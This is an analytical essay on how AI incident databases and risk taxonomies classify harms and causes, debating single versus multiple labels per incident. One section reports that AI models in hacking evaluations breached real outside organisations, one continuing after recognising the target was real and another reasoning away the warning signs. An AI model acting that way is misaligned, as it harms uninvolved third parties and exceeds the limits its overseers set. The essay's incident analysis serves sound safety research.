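The tracker's first ten types of harm come from a taxonomy by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose early labels appear on the Williams record. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) set out a general framework for other organisations to adapt, along with CSET's own version for the AI Incident Database. They classify each harm as either tangible or intangible, but never both. Tangible harm is harm that outsiders can observe and verify, such as a broken arm or lost income. Intangible harm includes discrimination and violations of privacy.

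An incident can still involve both tangible and intangible harm. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of the Dutch tax authority, which used a risk-scoring system and wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud. Many fell into debt, a tangible harm. Immigrant families were also accused disproportionately, an intangible harm, because the system treated a second nationality as a warning sign. At the top level of CSET's framework, each harm therefore belongs to only one category, but an incident can belong to both. One harm can also lead to another, as when psychological harm requires treatment that costs money. The framework counts these as two harms, so classifiers don't have to choose between them.

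CSET's framework deliberately lets definitions overlap at lower levels. Its version for the AI Incident Database has one category for unequal treatment based on a protected characteristic, such as race or religion, and another for violations of human rights, civil rights or democratic norms. Discrimination often violates civil rights too, but Hoffmann and Frase gave it its own category so they could study algorithmic bias separately from other violations. If the categories couldn't overlap, they would have had to exclude discrimination from rights violations, and counts of rights violations would have missed some of the clearest cases.

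Overlap between types of intangible harm causes few problems in the AI Incident Database because coders don't have to choose between them. The database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page shows that coders answer a separate question about each type. They record whether the incident involved harmful content such as hate speech, whether it violated someone's rights, and whether anyone was treated differently because of a protected characteristic, and they can answer "yes" to more than one. For tangible harm, coders assess whether it occurred or nearly occurred, then record the number of deaths and injuries.

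Many of the questions also allow "maybe" as an answer, so coders can record doubt separately from overlap, whereas MIT's "Other" covers both. A CSET coder who is sure that two harms occurred can answer "yes" twice, and one who can't tell whether the system used AI can answer "maybe". The instructions for discrimination are particularly strict. Coders should mark it only where there is clear evidence, never because they would expect it. Under that rule, a careful coder might have hesitated to mark discrimination in the Williams case but readily recorded a violation of his rights.

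CSET's form allows only one answer in some fields and overlapping answers in others. Coders choose one of three levels for how independently the system operated, but may enter several industries or several grounds of discrimination. The field for the system's application area, such as computer vision, is a compromise in which coders should pick the principal area where possible but may select more.

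CSET counts a harm as an AI harm if it would not have happened without the system, or had the system behaved differently. The system need not be the only cause, so CSET avoids the choice between causes that MIT's "main cause" seems to require. The Williams case meets this test because nobody would have suspected him without the false match, though this does not excuse the detectives. The 2017 crash of a driverless metro train into a wall in Delhi fails the test because staff had not applied the brakes after a maintenance check.

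In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) uses incidents from the same database to identify six mechanisms by which harm occurs. The three intentional mechanisms are systems designed to harm, misuse of other systems, and attacks on systems. The three unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and harm from using a working system in the wrong setting. She acknowledges that several can operate together. An attacker may break into a system in order to misuse it, and a faulty model often causes harm because the person checking it also fails. She classifies harm as unintentional unless there is evidence of intent. This makes the coding more consistent but predictably biases the data, because harm by developers who successfully conceal their intentions is recorded as unintentional.

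The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page counts 43 incidents with unequal treatment by race and 21 with unequal treatment by sex. An incident can involve both, so the number of distinct incidents is anywhere from 43 to 64. CSET annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then discontinued the work, so fewer than one in five of the 1,600 incidents in the MIT tracker can have these labels. Two people coded every incident independently, with dozens of fields to fill in. That is hard to keep up by hand as reports multiply, which may be why the MIT tracker uses a language model instead.

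### Databases for news, failures and the public

The OECD's incident monitor is larger, with about 19,500 incidents and hazards taken from news coverage. Software writes much of each entry. An entry has separate fields for the AI principles at stake, the industries involved, the people affected and the type of harm, and some of these fields can have more than one value. For example, the OECD lists both finance and real estate as industries for a warning that advanced AI could destroy the value of the world's assets.

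Each event can have only one type, however. It may be an incident (harm has happened), a hazard (harm could plausibly happen), complementary information (an update on or response to something earlier), a beneficial use or unrelated news. The OECD publishes an automatically generated reason for each choice. According to the published reason, a story about Anthropic warning of existential risks from its own AI is a hazard because no harm has occurred yet, and isn't complementary information because the warning is the story's "main focus". This tie-break is much like MIT's "most relevant category", though the task is easier because harm has either happened or it hasn't. A story that reports an injury and warns of worse to come would fit the definitions of both incident and hazard, and would presumably be classified as an incident.

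The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) collects evidence of failures in general-purpose AI systems and classifies it in two ways. AVID's *Taxonomy Library* describes an "effect view" for auditors, who want to know what went wrong, and a "lifecycle view" for developers, who want to know which stage of their work the problem belongs to. The effect view has three domains (security, ethics and performance), which split into categories and subcategories. The lifecycle view has six stages, from understanding the business problem to deployment. MIT's timing question has one answer for everything before deployment, whereas AVID divides that period into five stages, which should be more useful to a developer deciding whether to re-examine the data or the model.

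AVID presents its taxonomy as a space with three dimensions: domain, category and stage. Only two are independent, because choosing a category determines its domain. The two views, effect and stage, are still facets in Ranganathan's sense, and teams that prefer one view's headings don't have to give them up to suit teams that prefer the other's. But having two views doesn't settle overlaps within the effect view. A face-recognition system that makes more mistakes with Black faces has a performance problem and, on most people's understanding, an ethical one. The *Taxonomy Library* contains no rule for classifying such a case.

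Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) designed the taxonomy for AIAAIC, the incident repository that Charlie Pownall runs, so that campaigners, teachers and the general public could understand it and others could extend it or connect it to their own. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* describes how they built it from earlier taxonomies and the repository's own cases, revised it with experts on particular topics and tested it with crowdsourced annotators. Letting others add categories makes it harder to keep the categories mutually exclusive, because contributors have to check each new one against all the existing ones, and there is no way to enforce this in an open scheme.

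### What most databases do

The table covers the schemes whose documentation or published records give some indication of how many labels an item can have. It also includes AVID's two views.

| Scheme | What it classifies | Dimensions | Do definitions overlap? | Labels per item | If several categories fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues: causes | Risks described in published frameworks | Entity, intent, timing | No, because "Other" takes the overlap | One per question | Choose "Other" |
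| Slattery and colleagues: domains | The same risks | 7 domains with 24 subdomains | Yes | One | Choose the most relevant |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative: risks | Incidents | The two taxonomies above, and risk level under the EU AI Act | Yes, for domains | One per taxonomy, or per causal question | Choose one |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative: harms | Incidents | 13 types of harm, on five levels | Not stated, but one incident can cause several harms | A rating for all 13 | Rate each separately |
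| AI Incident Database: CSET taxonomy | Incidents | Harms, industry, autonomy and many others | Some do, such as discrimination and rights violations | Depends on the field | Answer each question separately, and enter several values where the field allows |
| OECD: type of event | News events | Incident, hazard, complementary information and others | Hardly | One | Go by actual harm, then by main focus |
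| OECD: other fields | The same events | Principles, industries, people affected, harms | Not stated | Several, at least for industries | List each |
| AVID | Failures of general-purpose AI | Effect and stage of development | Probably, between ethics and performance | Not stated | Not stated |

Coders commonly answer several separate questions about each item, and none of these databases relies on one all-purpose list. The AI Incident Database keeps three whole taxonomies, including one for goals, methods and failures. Designers usually allow only one answer for the kind of risk, the main cause or the type of event, but several for harms and industries. Where definitions overlap and only one answer is allowed, coders usually choose the one that seems most important.

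The practice looks much the same beyond these databases, according to Slattery and colleagues. They observe that many of the 74 frameworks put comprehensive coverage ahead of mutual exclusivity, while others keep their lists short and leave some risks out, but they don't say how many belong to each group. The frameworks that aimed for comprehensive coverage may not have achieved it, since the average framework addressed only 8 of the 24 subdomains and the broadest addressed only 20.

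The databases' shared use of a single label is weak evidence that the practice is good, because they are not independent. The MIT tracker takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database, its risk categories from the Repository and most of its harm categories from CSET, and the AI Incident Database then publishes labels from the tracker's classifier. A single label is also easier to store and chart, so it could be popular even if it served researchers badly. The MIT team itself may not keep the rule. In its June 2026 update, the team proposes having models score the relevance of all seven domains to each incident, so that an incident with several risks would no longer have to appear under only one.

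## Whether a single path leads back to the source of failure

A strict taxonomy gives each risk a single path back to its source, which other designers regard as the main reason to have one. A tracker that scored every domain would lose this advantage. Kumar, Tapwal and Maple (2026), in *DriveSafe*, claim it for a taxonomy of 129 risks from driving assistants, software based on large language models that lets drivers ask the car questions in ordinary speech.

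### The argument in DriveSafe

DriveSafe has four levels. The top level has four domains (Technical, Business, Societal and Ethical), which Kumar and colleagues define as high-level sources of failure. Each domain contains categories, which describe the context where a risk occurs. Categories contain failure modes, which describe how the model goes wrong, and failure modes contain atomic risks, which are specific enough to test with one question to the assistant. Kumar and colleagues' worked example runs from Societal Risk through "Equity & Inclusion" and "Public Confusion" to "Imprecise Risk Communication", in which the assistant describes road hazards in vague or contradictory terms.

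Formally, the taxonomy is a set T of rows, each made up of a domain d, a category c, a failure mode f and an atomic risk r. If R is the set of all atomic risks, the rows obey one rule:

∀r ∈ R, ∃!(d, c, f) such that (d, c, f, r) ∈ T

Kumar and colleagues assign every atomic risk to exactly one combination of domain, category and failure mode. They say this makes all risks mutually exclusive and "traceable to a specific source of failure".

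The rule can't guarantee exclusivity, because it governs the rows of a table and leaves the meaning of the entries open. "Contradictory or Vague Replies" has its own path under Business, and a muddled answer about a road hazard would fit that entry as well as it fits "Imprecise Risk Communication". The promise of traceability is more interesting. It depends on an argument that the paper leaves implicit:

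1. Each risk has one main source.
2. The upper levels of the taxonomy name sources.
3. Therefore, the one path above a risk identifies its source.

A defender can make the claim about single sources true by defining risks more and more narrowly until each has one cause. "The assistant misstates the law" has many possible sources, but DriveSafe has separate entries for hallucination (the model generates made-up information), query parsing errors (it misinterprets the question) and missing localization (it lacks the car's location). Each of these has one immediate source, more or less by definition, and each calls for different engineering work. This is the best argument for a partition because it doesn't assume that failures naturally have single causes.

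The difficulty then falls to whoever has to classify a real failure. Suppose an assistant tells a driver in London that she may turn left at a red light, which is illegal. The wrong answer looks the same whether the model invented the rule, misread the question or placed the car in another country. Someone has to inspect the system to find the source before they can choose the right path. The path is a useful record of the diagnosis for later readers, but it doesn't help anyone make the diagnosis.

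DriveSafe does provide a more modest kind of traceability in testing. Kumar and colleagues wrote one scenario and one question for each of the 129 atomic risks, so when a model answers a question it should have refused, the tester knows which risk is involved. The tester still doesn't know why the model answered, because weak safety training or badly written instructions from the car maker could produce the same response.

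### Where the headings lead

DriveSafe's domains are only partly a list of sources. Technical risks arise from reasoning limitations and retrieval errors, which are clearly sources, and Business risks reflect incentives such as avoiding compliance, which can be sources too. But the Societal domain covers bias, stereotyping and "social harm propagated through model responses", so it is largely about consequences, and the Ethical domain covers situations that call for moral judgment. An engineer who traces "Imprecise Risk Communication" upward reaches public confusion, then inequity, then society, which follows the harm as it spreads instead of leading back to its source. One likely source is a model that doesn't indicate its confidence. DriveSafe lists this as "No Confidence Indication", but in the Technical domain, on a different path.

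Each step up a hierarchy leads to a broader description, and it leads to an earlier event in the causal chain only if the designer builds every level out of causes. DriveSafe lists "Harmful Advice" under Technical, and "Unsafe Advice Violates Law" and "Media Coverage of Dangerous Advice" under Business, although one dangerous answer could lead to all three in turn. A coder who learns of the case from a newspaper might well choose the entry about media coverage, whose path leads to the company's reputation.

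A single defect can also appear in several domains. All four domains have an entry for a model whose output nobody can explain: "No Explanation for Decision" (Technical), "Lack of Explanation for Refusals" (Business), "Model Cannot Explain Output in Court" (Ethical) and "AI Behavior Appears Inexplicable" (Societal). Each entry has one path, as the formula requires, but the four paths end at four different "sources" for what may be the same weakness.

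Kumar and colleagues say that failure modes recur across domains and categories, and they regard this as a strength because it makes cross-cutting analysis possible. The formula permits recurrence because it fixes a path only for each atomic risk, so DriveSafe need not be a tree. But recurrence also makes failures harder to trace, since a failure mode that appears under several domains doesn't lead back to any one of them. In the published table, similar failure modes also tend to have different names in different domains, so readers have to spot the resemblance themselves.

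### Separate lists for causes and harms

Before DriveSafe appeared, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, criticised the MIT Repository for a similar mixture. They point out that its two taxonomies don't cleanly separate cause from effect, because a domain such as "AI system safety, failures, and limitations" can itself be a cause. They propose one taxonomy for harms and another for risk sources. The harm taxonomy separates direct harms, which result from what AI systems produce or do, from the side effects of building and running them, such as environmental damage from energy use. The source taxonomy has five facets: intent, entity, failure dynamics, technical attributes, and the stage at which the risk emerges.

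Gipiškis and colleagues intend the answers within each facet to be mutually exclusive, and achieve this partly by adding answers for mixed cases. For example, the entity behind a risk can be a human, an AI, or a "Combination of humans and AI". The arrest of Robert Williams would fit the combination. That label is more informative than MIT's "Other", but a reader still can't tell from it what the software and the detectives each did wrong.

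They are less confident about technical causes. They observe that a model that generates falsehoods could be displaying a capability for fiction or an inadequacy at telling the truth. When a system fails, outsiders may be unable to identify the type of technical failure, and "it is often a combination of several factors". They take their definition of a risk source from an international standard, and it allows for this by covering anything that can give rise to risk "alone or in combination". Their list of harms also includes some causes, such as "Criminal activities" and "Deception", which are things people do that lead to harm. Gipiškis and colleagues conclude that there is no obvious best way to organise risk sources, and that having a complete list matters more.

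Their facet for failure dynamics poses the most serious problem for the single-source premise. It separates isolated failures, where one part of a system breaks, from system failures, where the harm comes from parts interacting. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms at various companies triggered one another and erased more than $1 trillion from the US stock market within minutes. According to Gipiškis and colleagues, each algorithm was working as intended, so an investigator would have found no defective one.

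The premise of a single path holds up better for some risks than for others. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, extends the same set of facets and distinguishes linear causal pathways from non-linear ones, which involve feedback and cascading effects. A person using a capable model to make a biological weapon is a linear pathway with a single agent. When several agents interact, it may be impossible to trace the harm to any one of them. Chin also draws pathways from a hazard to an event to its consequences, and concedes that choosing which contributing source to call the hazard is somewhat subjective. For weapons, Chin chooses the model's capabilities, which AI companies already test for, whereas a police analyst might start the same pathway with the person who wanted the weapon.

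### A partition with one principle

A partition by cause can still be well made. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) divides harms that AI causes on a societal scale by accountability alone, using five yes-or-no questions. Each "yes" leads to the next question, and the first "no" determines the type.

| Question | Type if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Diffusion of responsibility |
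| Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Bigger than expected |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Worse than expected |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | Willful indifference |
| Are they primarily state actors? | Criminal weaponization (state weaponization if the answer is yes) |

The method comes from fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers start from an accident they want to avoid and branch out into the conditions that could cause it. Each question has two possible answers, so every case ends in exactly one of the six types. The order of the questions removes any overlap. For example, if an army fights with an AI weapon that no single group is accountable for creating, the case is classified at the first question, before the one about states.

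TASRA's headings all concern the people who created the technology and what they expected, so a reader who follows a path learns something about the origin of the harm. Critch and Russell don't claim that the structure alone achieves this. They point out that sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also give two exhaustive categories, with no benefit to anyone. Single paths don't guarantee a useful taxonomy either, since DriveSafe's formula would still hold if its four domains had nothing to do with the source of failure.

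Critch and Russell consider Yampolskiy's scheme, from which MIT's Causal Taxonomy developed, incomplete because he assumed that a system's creators share one intention. Their "diffusion of responsibility" type covers cases like the flash crash, where nobody is uniquely accountable. Such a case still has a single path, but the path leads to a category for harms with no single source.

The scheme has limits as a tool for tracing failures. Someone has to judge who is "primarily" accountable, and the later questions are about creators, so they help little when a user was careless. The scheme also lacks the "and" gate, which engineers use in ordinary fault trees to record that two faults had to occur together.

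### What incident records reveal about causes

Whether failures usually have one source is partly an empirical question, and researchers have tried to answer it from incident reports. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy that the AI Incident Database uses. Because outsiders seldom know exactly why an AI system failed, an annotator first records what the system was for, which news reports nearly always mention. The annotator then uses earlier incidents with the same goal, along with expert knowledge, to infer which technology was probably involved and which technical failures probably occurred.

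Annotators can give an incident as many causes as they think apply, and create new labels if the existing ones don't fit. They mark each label "known" if they are nearly certain of it, or "potential" if they are less sure but still think it likely. They also link each label to a passage in the reports and can explain their reasoning in a comment, so readers can see how they reached a conclusion and disagree with it.

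In an early trial, experts in machine learning and AI safety annotated 41 incidents and gave them an average of 3.78 technical failure causes each. Some of those causes may be rival guesses about the same fault, so the average is weaker evidence against single sources than it looks. Pittaras and McGregor report that 49% of all labels were "known", but don't give the figure for causes alone. Their averages imply about 304 labels, roughly 148 of them known. Goals and methods account for about 149 labels, so it is possible that none of the causes was known. If instead every goal was known and all the other known labels were causes, there would be about 2.4 known causes per incident. The trial is therefore better evidence of how little outsiders know than of how many causes a failure has. A rule of one cause per incident would have required the annotators to pick one of their guesses and record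 it without showing their uncertainty.

The 2022 version covers only technical causes, although the AI Incident Database describes the taxonomy as also including "process factors". Pittaras and McGregor planned to add other perspectives because incidents typically have many kinds of cause.

Hoffmann's six mechanisms of harm include human causes. To check them, she applied them to a random sample of 200 incidents from the same database. AI failure was the most common, with 89 incidents, and the totals for the six mechanisms exceed 200 because several can contribute to one incident. In 48 cases she could not tell from the public evidence whether somebody had built a system to do harm or had misused an existing one. The difference matters because the first calls for action against the developer and the second for action against the user. A coder who had to give each incident a single path would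 be guessing for nearly a quarter of the sample.

Two of Hoffmann's examples suggest that even an expert's choice of main cause can be somewhat arbitrary. Under AI failures, she counts at least eleven incidents of wrongful arrest after faulty face recognition. Under failed human oversight, she describes voice-recognition software meant to catch people cheating on an English test for British visas. The software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious, human reviewers declared more than half of those tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas as a result. In both examples the software produced bad matches and the people who should have questioned them didn't. Hoffmann's scheme allows both mechanisms for both examples, so she doesn't contradict herself. But a single-path database that followed her headings would list the arrests under faulty software and the visas under human error,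 and a search for either problem would miss one of the two examples.

### The arrest and a case from 2026

The Williams case has at least three causes that each seem to have been necessary: the false match, Detective Bussa's failure to check it, and the supervisor's approval of the warrant request. CSET asks whether a harm would have happened without the AI system. A coder can apply the same test to each of these causes, but it gives the same answer for all three, so it can't identify the main one.

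The causes of the second case are better documented, though much of the documentation comes from the company responsible. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic found the incidents after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, days after OpenAI had disclosed a breach by its own models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were supposed to attack fictional targets in a closed environment run by a partner company. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environment was connected to the internet, although the models had been told it wasn't.

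The OECD incident monitor entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) reduces the breaches to one cause, a malfunction due to misconfiguration. That is a defensible choice of main cause, because the models could not have reached anyone if the internet connection had been closed. But there are other candidates. Anthropic acknowledges that live monitoring could have exposed the problem sooner, and that clearer instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar in the US Congress emphasises that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months. The models' conduct is another candidate. One continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, another found signs of this and reasoned them away, and a third stopped.

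Anthropic's view of the cause changed within weeks. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model behaving in ways its developers don't want), while admitting that the distinction isn't sharp. By the end of August, according to a statement quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, it blamed operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Part of the change may be due to a separate incident, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses alongside the first three. The UK AI Security Institute had given a model internet access on purpose, and the model still took unauthorised actions, so a misconfigured connection can't explain that incident. A further assessment from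 Anthropic mentions renewed efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour, which would put one source of the problem in training, before the tests began.

The next table applies both designs to the two cases. It extends Pittaras and McGregor's "known" and "potential" markers to human and organisational causes, which their list leaves out.

| Design | Arrest of Robert Williams | Breaches during testing |
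|---|---|---|
| One path | False match, overreliance or weak oversight | Misconfiguration, weak monitoring or the models' conduct |
| Several causes, marked by certainty | Known: false match, overreliance, weak oversight. Potential: unequal accuracy across groups | Known: misconfiguration, weak monitoring, one model's decision to continue. Potential: training that encouraged such conduct |

If only one label were allowed, an editor who filed the breaches under misconfiguration in July would have had to choose at the end of August between moving them, which would hide the original fault, and leaving them in place, which would omit the new findings. With several labels, the editor could add the findings to the record. The markers also help a coder classify the arrest, because they let the coder mention unequal accuracy without implying that one case can prove it.

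### Responsibility and repair

People who favour a partition can reply that listing several causes makes it easy for everyone to do nothing. The vendor can blame the detectives, the detectives can blame the software, and both can blame the missing policy. If the record names one main cause, someone is responsible for fixing it. Hoffmann's reasoning supports part of this argument. She separates harmful design from misuse, even though they overlap, because this helps people choose the right remedy for each.

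This is a good argument for making one party responsible, but it no longer supports the original claim about traceability. The main cause is now whichever one somebody has decided to act on, and two editors with the same facts could reasonably decide differently. One party can also take responsibility for fixing several causes. Anthropic did this after the breaches, although some of the causes involved its partner. It wrote that "many factors contributed" and that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It then announced changes to containment and monitoring, new rules for outside testers and changes to the models, as ITPro reports.

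People may also choose the main cause that suits them. A police department has an interest in classifying a failure as faulty software, and a vendor in classifying it as officer carelessness. An AI company may prefer to conclude that it misconfigured a test rather than that it trained a model that attacks strangers. This is a reason to treat Anthropic's July judgment with some caution. Its August judgment needs less caution because it was less flattering to the company.

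When a harm had several causes and each was necessary, repairing any one of them would have prevented it, so the partition side is right that a repair can begin from a single cause. Detroit could probably have avoided the Williams arrest just by requiring independent evidence before a warrant. But the software would still have made the false match, and the next police force to use it would have had to discover the weakness for itself.

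## What one label per risk hides from cross-cutting analysis

That police force could learn about the weakness in advance if an incident database showed how often false matches and unchecked arrests occur together. Measuring this is an example of cross-cutting analysis, the study of features that recur or combine across a taxonomy's main categories. Such analysis often requires more than one label per incident.

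How much a coder has to record depends on the research question. To find out how often two failures occur together, a researcher needs both labels on the same incident. To find out which failures lead to which harms, the researcher needs at least one label from a list of failures and one from a list of harms. Finding out who suffers several harms at once is harder, because each harm has to be linked to a person. Robert Williams suffered both loss of liberty and distress, while his daughters were distressed but never in custody. A record that lists both harms for the incident as a whole doesn't show this difference.

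### Two failures in 100 incidents

Suppose a database contains 100 incidents. False output plays a part in 60 of them, overreliance in 40, and both in 25. So 35 involve only false output, 15 involve only overreliance, and 25 involve neither. If coders can choose only one label per incident, they need a rule for the 25 incidents that involve both.

| Rule | False output | Overreliance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
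| Record every label that fits | 60 | 40 | 25 |
| One label, ties go to false output | 60 | 15 | Not recorded |
| One label, ties go to overreliance | 35 | 40 | Not recorded |

False output looks four times as common as overreliance under one tie rule and slightly less common under the other. The incidents are the same, so the tie rule alone determines the ranking. Neither single-label row shows the 25 incidents that fit both categories. A reader who sees 60 and 15, and knows that ties went to false output, can work out only that the overlap is between 0 and 60. Anyone with both rows could subtract 35 from 60 to get the 25, but a database can produce both rows only if its coders recorded the ties.

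The missing number affects decisions about prevention. If both failures were necessary in each of the 25 shared incidents, as they seem to have been in the Williams case, teaching users to check the software's output could have prevented 40 incidents, but a reader of the second row would expect it to prevent 15. Multi-label counts can also mislead, because someone who adds 60 and 40 might think that fixing both problems would have prevented 100 incidents rather than 75.

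The overlap of 25 incidents is large enough to matter for prevention, but it isn't evidence that the two failures go together. If they were unrelated, 60% of the 40 overreliance incidents, or 24, would still involve false output by chance. A researcher can make this comparison only with the multi-label record. In the single-label versions, the two failures never occur together, so they look like alternatives.

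### Diabetes on death certificates

Public health statisticians have long faced the same problem. A doctor can list several conditions on a death certificate, but for the main statistics, officials select one underlying cause, the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to the death. They can also compile multiple-cause statistics, which count every condition on the certificate.

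If a woman with diabetes dies of a heart attack, the underlying-cause tables may count her only under heart disease, while the multiple-cause tables count her under both. Diabetes contributes to many deaths that officials attribute to something else, so its count is much higher in the multiple-cause tables. The higher count includes people whose diabetes made little difference, but a health ministry that saw only the lower count would underestimate how many deaths better diabetes care might delay. Statisticians keep both because single-cause totals match the number of deaths, and multiple-cause records show which diseases occur together.

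### Harms, failures and victims in 499 incidents

For AI, the most useful measurements come from *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, by Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025). They collected 499 generative AI incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC's repository. Two of the researchers coded each incident by hand, recording the system's type of output, up to two groups of people affected, up to two harms, and every failure mode that applied. If an incident had more than two harms, they recorded the two most severe.

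The taxonomy assigns each of its 41 harms to exactly one of 12 categories. It groups its 14 failure modes by the stage where they arise: design, development and evaluation, release, or use. The categories therefore form a tidy hierarchy, but one incident can appear in it several times.

The published counts add up to 802 harm labels. If each of the 499 incidents had at least one harm, about 303 had two, and allowing only one harm per incident would have discarded 38% of the labels. Allowing only one failure mode per incident would have discarded far fewer, because there are 557 failure-mode labels and at most 58 incidents had more than one. The coding instructions may explain part of this difference. Coders were asked for the issue that "most proximally contributed" to the harm, which could have discouraged them from adding causes further back.

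Li and colleagues then counted how often each harm occurred with each failure mode and type of victim. Malicious use was the most common failure mode, with 198 incidents, but the kind of incident varied with the harm. Those that harmed someone's autonomy were mostly impersonations, such as deepfakes of executives that fraudsters used to steal from their companies. Most of those that caused psychological harm involved pornographic images made without the victim's knowledge. A single count of malicious use would combine these incidents, though a bank and a school would need very different defences.

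Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system. The failures behind those harms mostly arose in use, while harms to users occurred most often with hallucination. Li and colleagues infer that tests of a model's capabilities mainly address harm to its users, and that protecting everyone else requires studying how people use it. They could not have reached this conclusion from a database with one all-purpose label, in which a deepfake fraud might be filed under "malicious use", "financial loss" or "harm to third parties". One label for each of the three questions would have been enough, though, because none of these findings depends on an incident having two failure modes.

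In one group of court cases, someone submitted AI-generated falsehoods to a court, usually citations of cases that don't exist. The coders recorded both hallucination, because the model had invented the material, and improper use, because the person submitting it had not checked it. Li and colleagues judge that both were necessary for the harm. There were at most 13 such incidents, but the whole dataset has only 23 incidents of improper use. If each incident could have only one label, a tie rule that favoured hallucination could have removed more than half of those 23 and made improper use look rare.

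The pair of labels also supports Li and colleagues' recommendation to teach the public what these systems can't do, since preventing either failure would have been enough. A Canadian lawyer who cited invented cases in a divorce said she hadn't known that ChatGPT could hallucinate.

### Missing safeguards in incidents involving children

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, followed a similar method with 1,331 incidents involving children, but allowed only one failure mode for each. When several failures contributed, their coders recorded the one closest to the harm. The paper describes three incidents in full and names the contributing failures left out of the counts, so readers can see what the rule removes.

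In one of the three cases, which closely resembles the Williams case, an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The coders recorded a reliability failure but didn't count the lack of a human check on the alert before armed officers responded. In another case, a fourteen-year-old boy died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. The coders recorded overreliance or misleadingly humanlike design, but not the lack of any referral to crisis help. In the third, students in Spain used an app to make fake nude images of classmates. The coders recorded malicious use, but not the app's failure to restrict images of identifiable minors.

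A safeguard was missing in all three cases, but none of their codes reflects this. The effect on the totals could be large. The family of human, organisational and deployment failures has 779 incidents, of which 771 belong to three failure modes: violation of contextual norms, breach of rules or regulations, and overreliance or misleading design. That leaves at most eight incidents of inadequate oversight, out of 1,331. The Baltimore case suggests that coders often had a more immediate failure mode to choose, so a school board that looked only at this figure might underestimate how often human oversight fails.

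Recording only the closest failure for each incident also weakens one of the recommendations. Malicious use is the recorded failure in 100 of the 447 incidents of sexualization and sexual exploitation, and Jiao and colleagues conclude that controls on misuse alone would miss most of these incidents. But malicious use may also have contributed to many of the other 347, and controls on misuse might have prevented some of those, so the counts can't establish the conclusion, though it may still be right.

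Jiao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say they illustrate combinations of failures through cases rather than measure them. They also write that severe harms to children "are usually multi-factor". The three cases make that plausible, but a dataset that records only one failure per incident can't show how often severe harms have several factors.

### People harmed in the same incident

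Researchers can also give one incident several labels for who was harmed. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) sorted the people and organisations harmed in 962 entries of the AI Incident Database into eight groups, and counted an incident under more than one group where needed. It found harm to the public in 39% of incidents, to users in 35% and to vulnerable individuals in 34%. These three shares add up to 108%, so some incidents must have harmed more than one of these groups.

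Richards and colleagues used the Jaccard index to measure how often groups appear together. It divides the number of incidents with both labels by the number with at least one. In the example of 100 incidents, the index for false output and overreliance is 25 / 75, or one third. If each incident gets only one label, the index is always zero, even when both risks were present.

However, two labels on one incident can refer to the same person or to partly different groups. When a chatbot from Yandex, a Russian technology company, gave racist and violent answers, Richards and colleagues tagged both users and vulnerable people as harmed. These groups overlapped only partly, since some users belonged to no vulnerable group and some members of the groups the chatbot insulted never used it. When a school's AI system harms a student, "vulnerable" and "public" usually both describe that student, who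 is vulnerable as a child and can't opt out of school.

A count of label pairs can't distinguish an incident with two kinds of victim from one with a single victim who fits two descriptions. The difference matters to a regulator deciding how many people need compensation, or which of them face several disadvantages at once. Multi-label coding helps identify the incidents worth reading, but answering either question requires a separate entry for each victim.

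### Overlap by design in risk assessment

Incident databases record past harms, but people who assess a new AI system have to look for harms that haven't happened yet. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) deliberately let categories overlap for this purpose in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Probabilistic risk assessment comes from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers trace the sequences of events that could end in an accident and estimate how likely and severe each one is.

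The taxonomy in their version for AI has five levels. The top level has four categories: capabilities (what the system can do), domain knowledge (what it knows), affordances (what its surroundings and connections let it do), and impact domains (where harm would fall). These divide into groups of aspects, then single aspects such as "Autonomous Data Management", then clusters of hazards, and finally individual hazards such as a critical failure of the power grid. Wisakanto and colleagues aim for broad structural coverage in the top three levels, but they treat the individual hazards as examples and expect assessors to add others that suit the system.

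Wisakanto and colleagues permit overlap between categories instead of "enforcing strict mutual exclusivity". They argue that overlap makes coverage more complete, because AI risks are interconnected and often cross category boundaries, and that it makes interactions between risks easier to analyse.

Overlapping categories can help an assessor cover more hazards. The assessor takes one aspect at a time, imagines it at the highest level plausible for the system, holds the others constant, and asks what harm becomes possible. If a hazard fits under both cybersecurity knowledge and access to the internet, the assessor has two chances to think of it. Under a strict partition, the assessor would have only one chance, and could miss the hazard if tired or unimaginative at that point.

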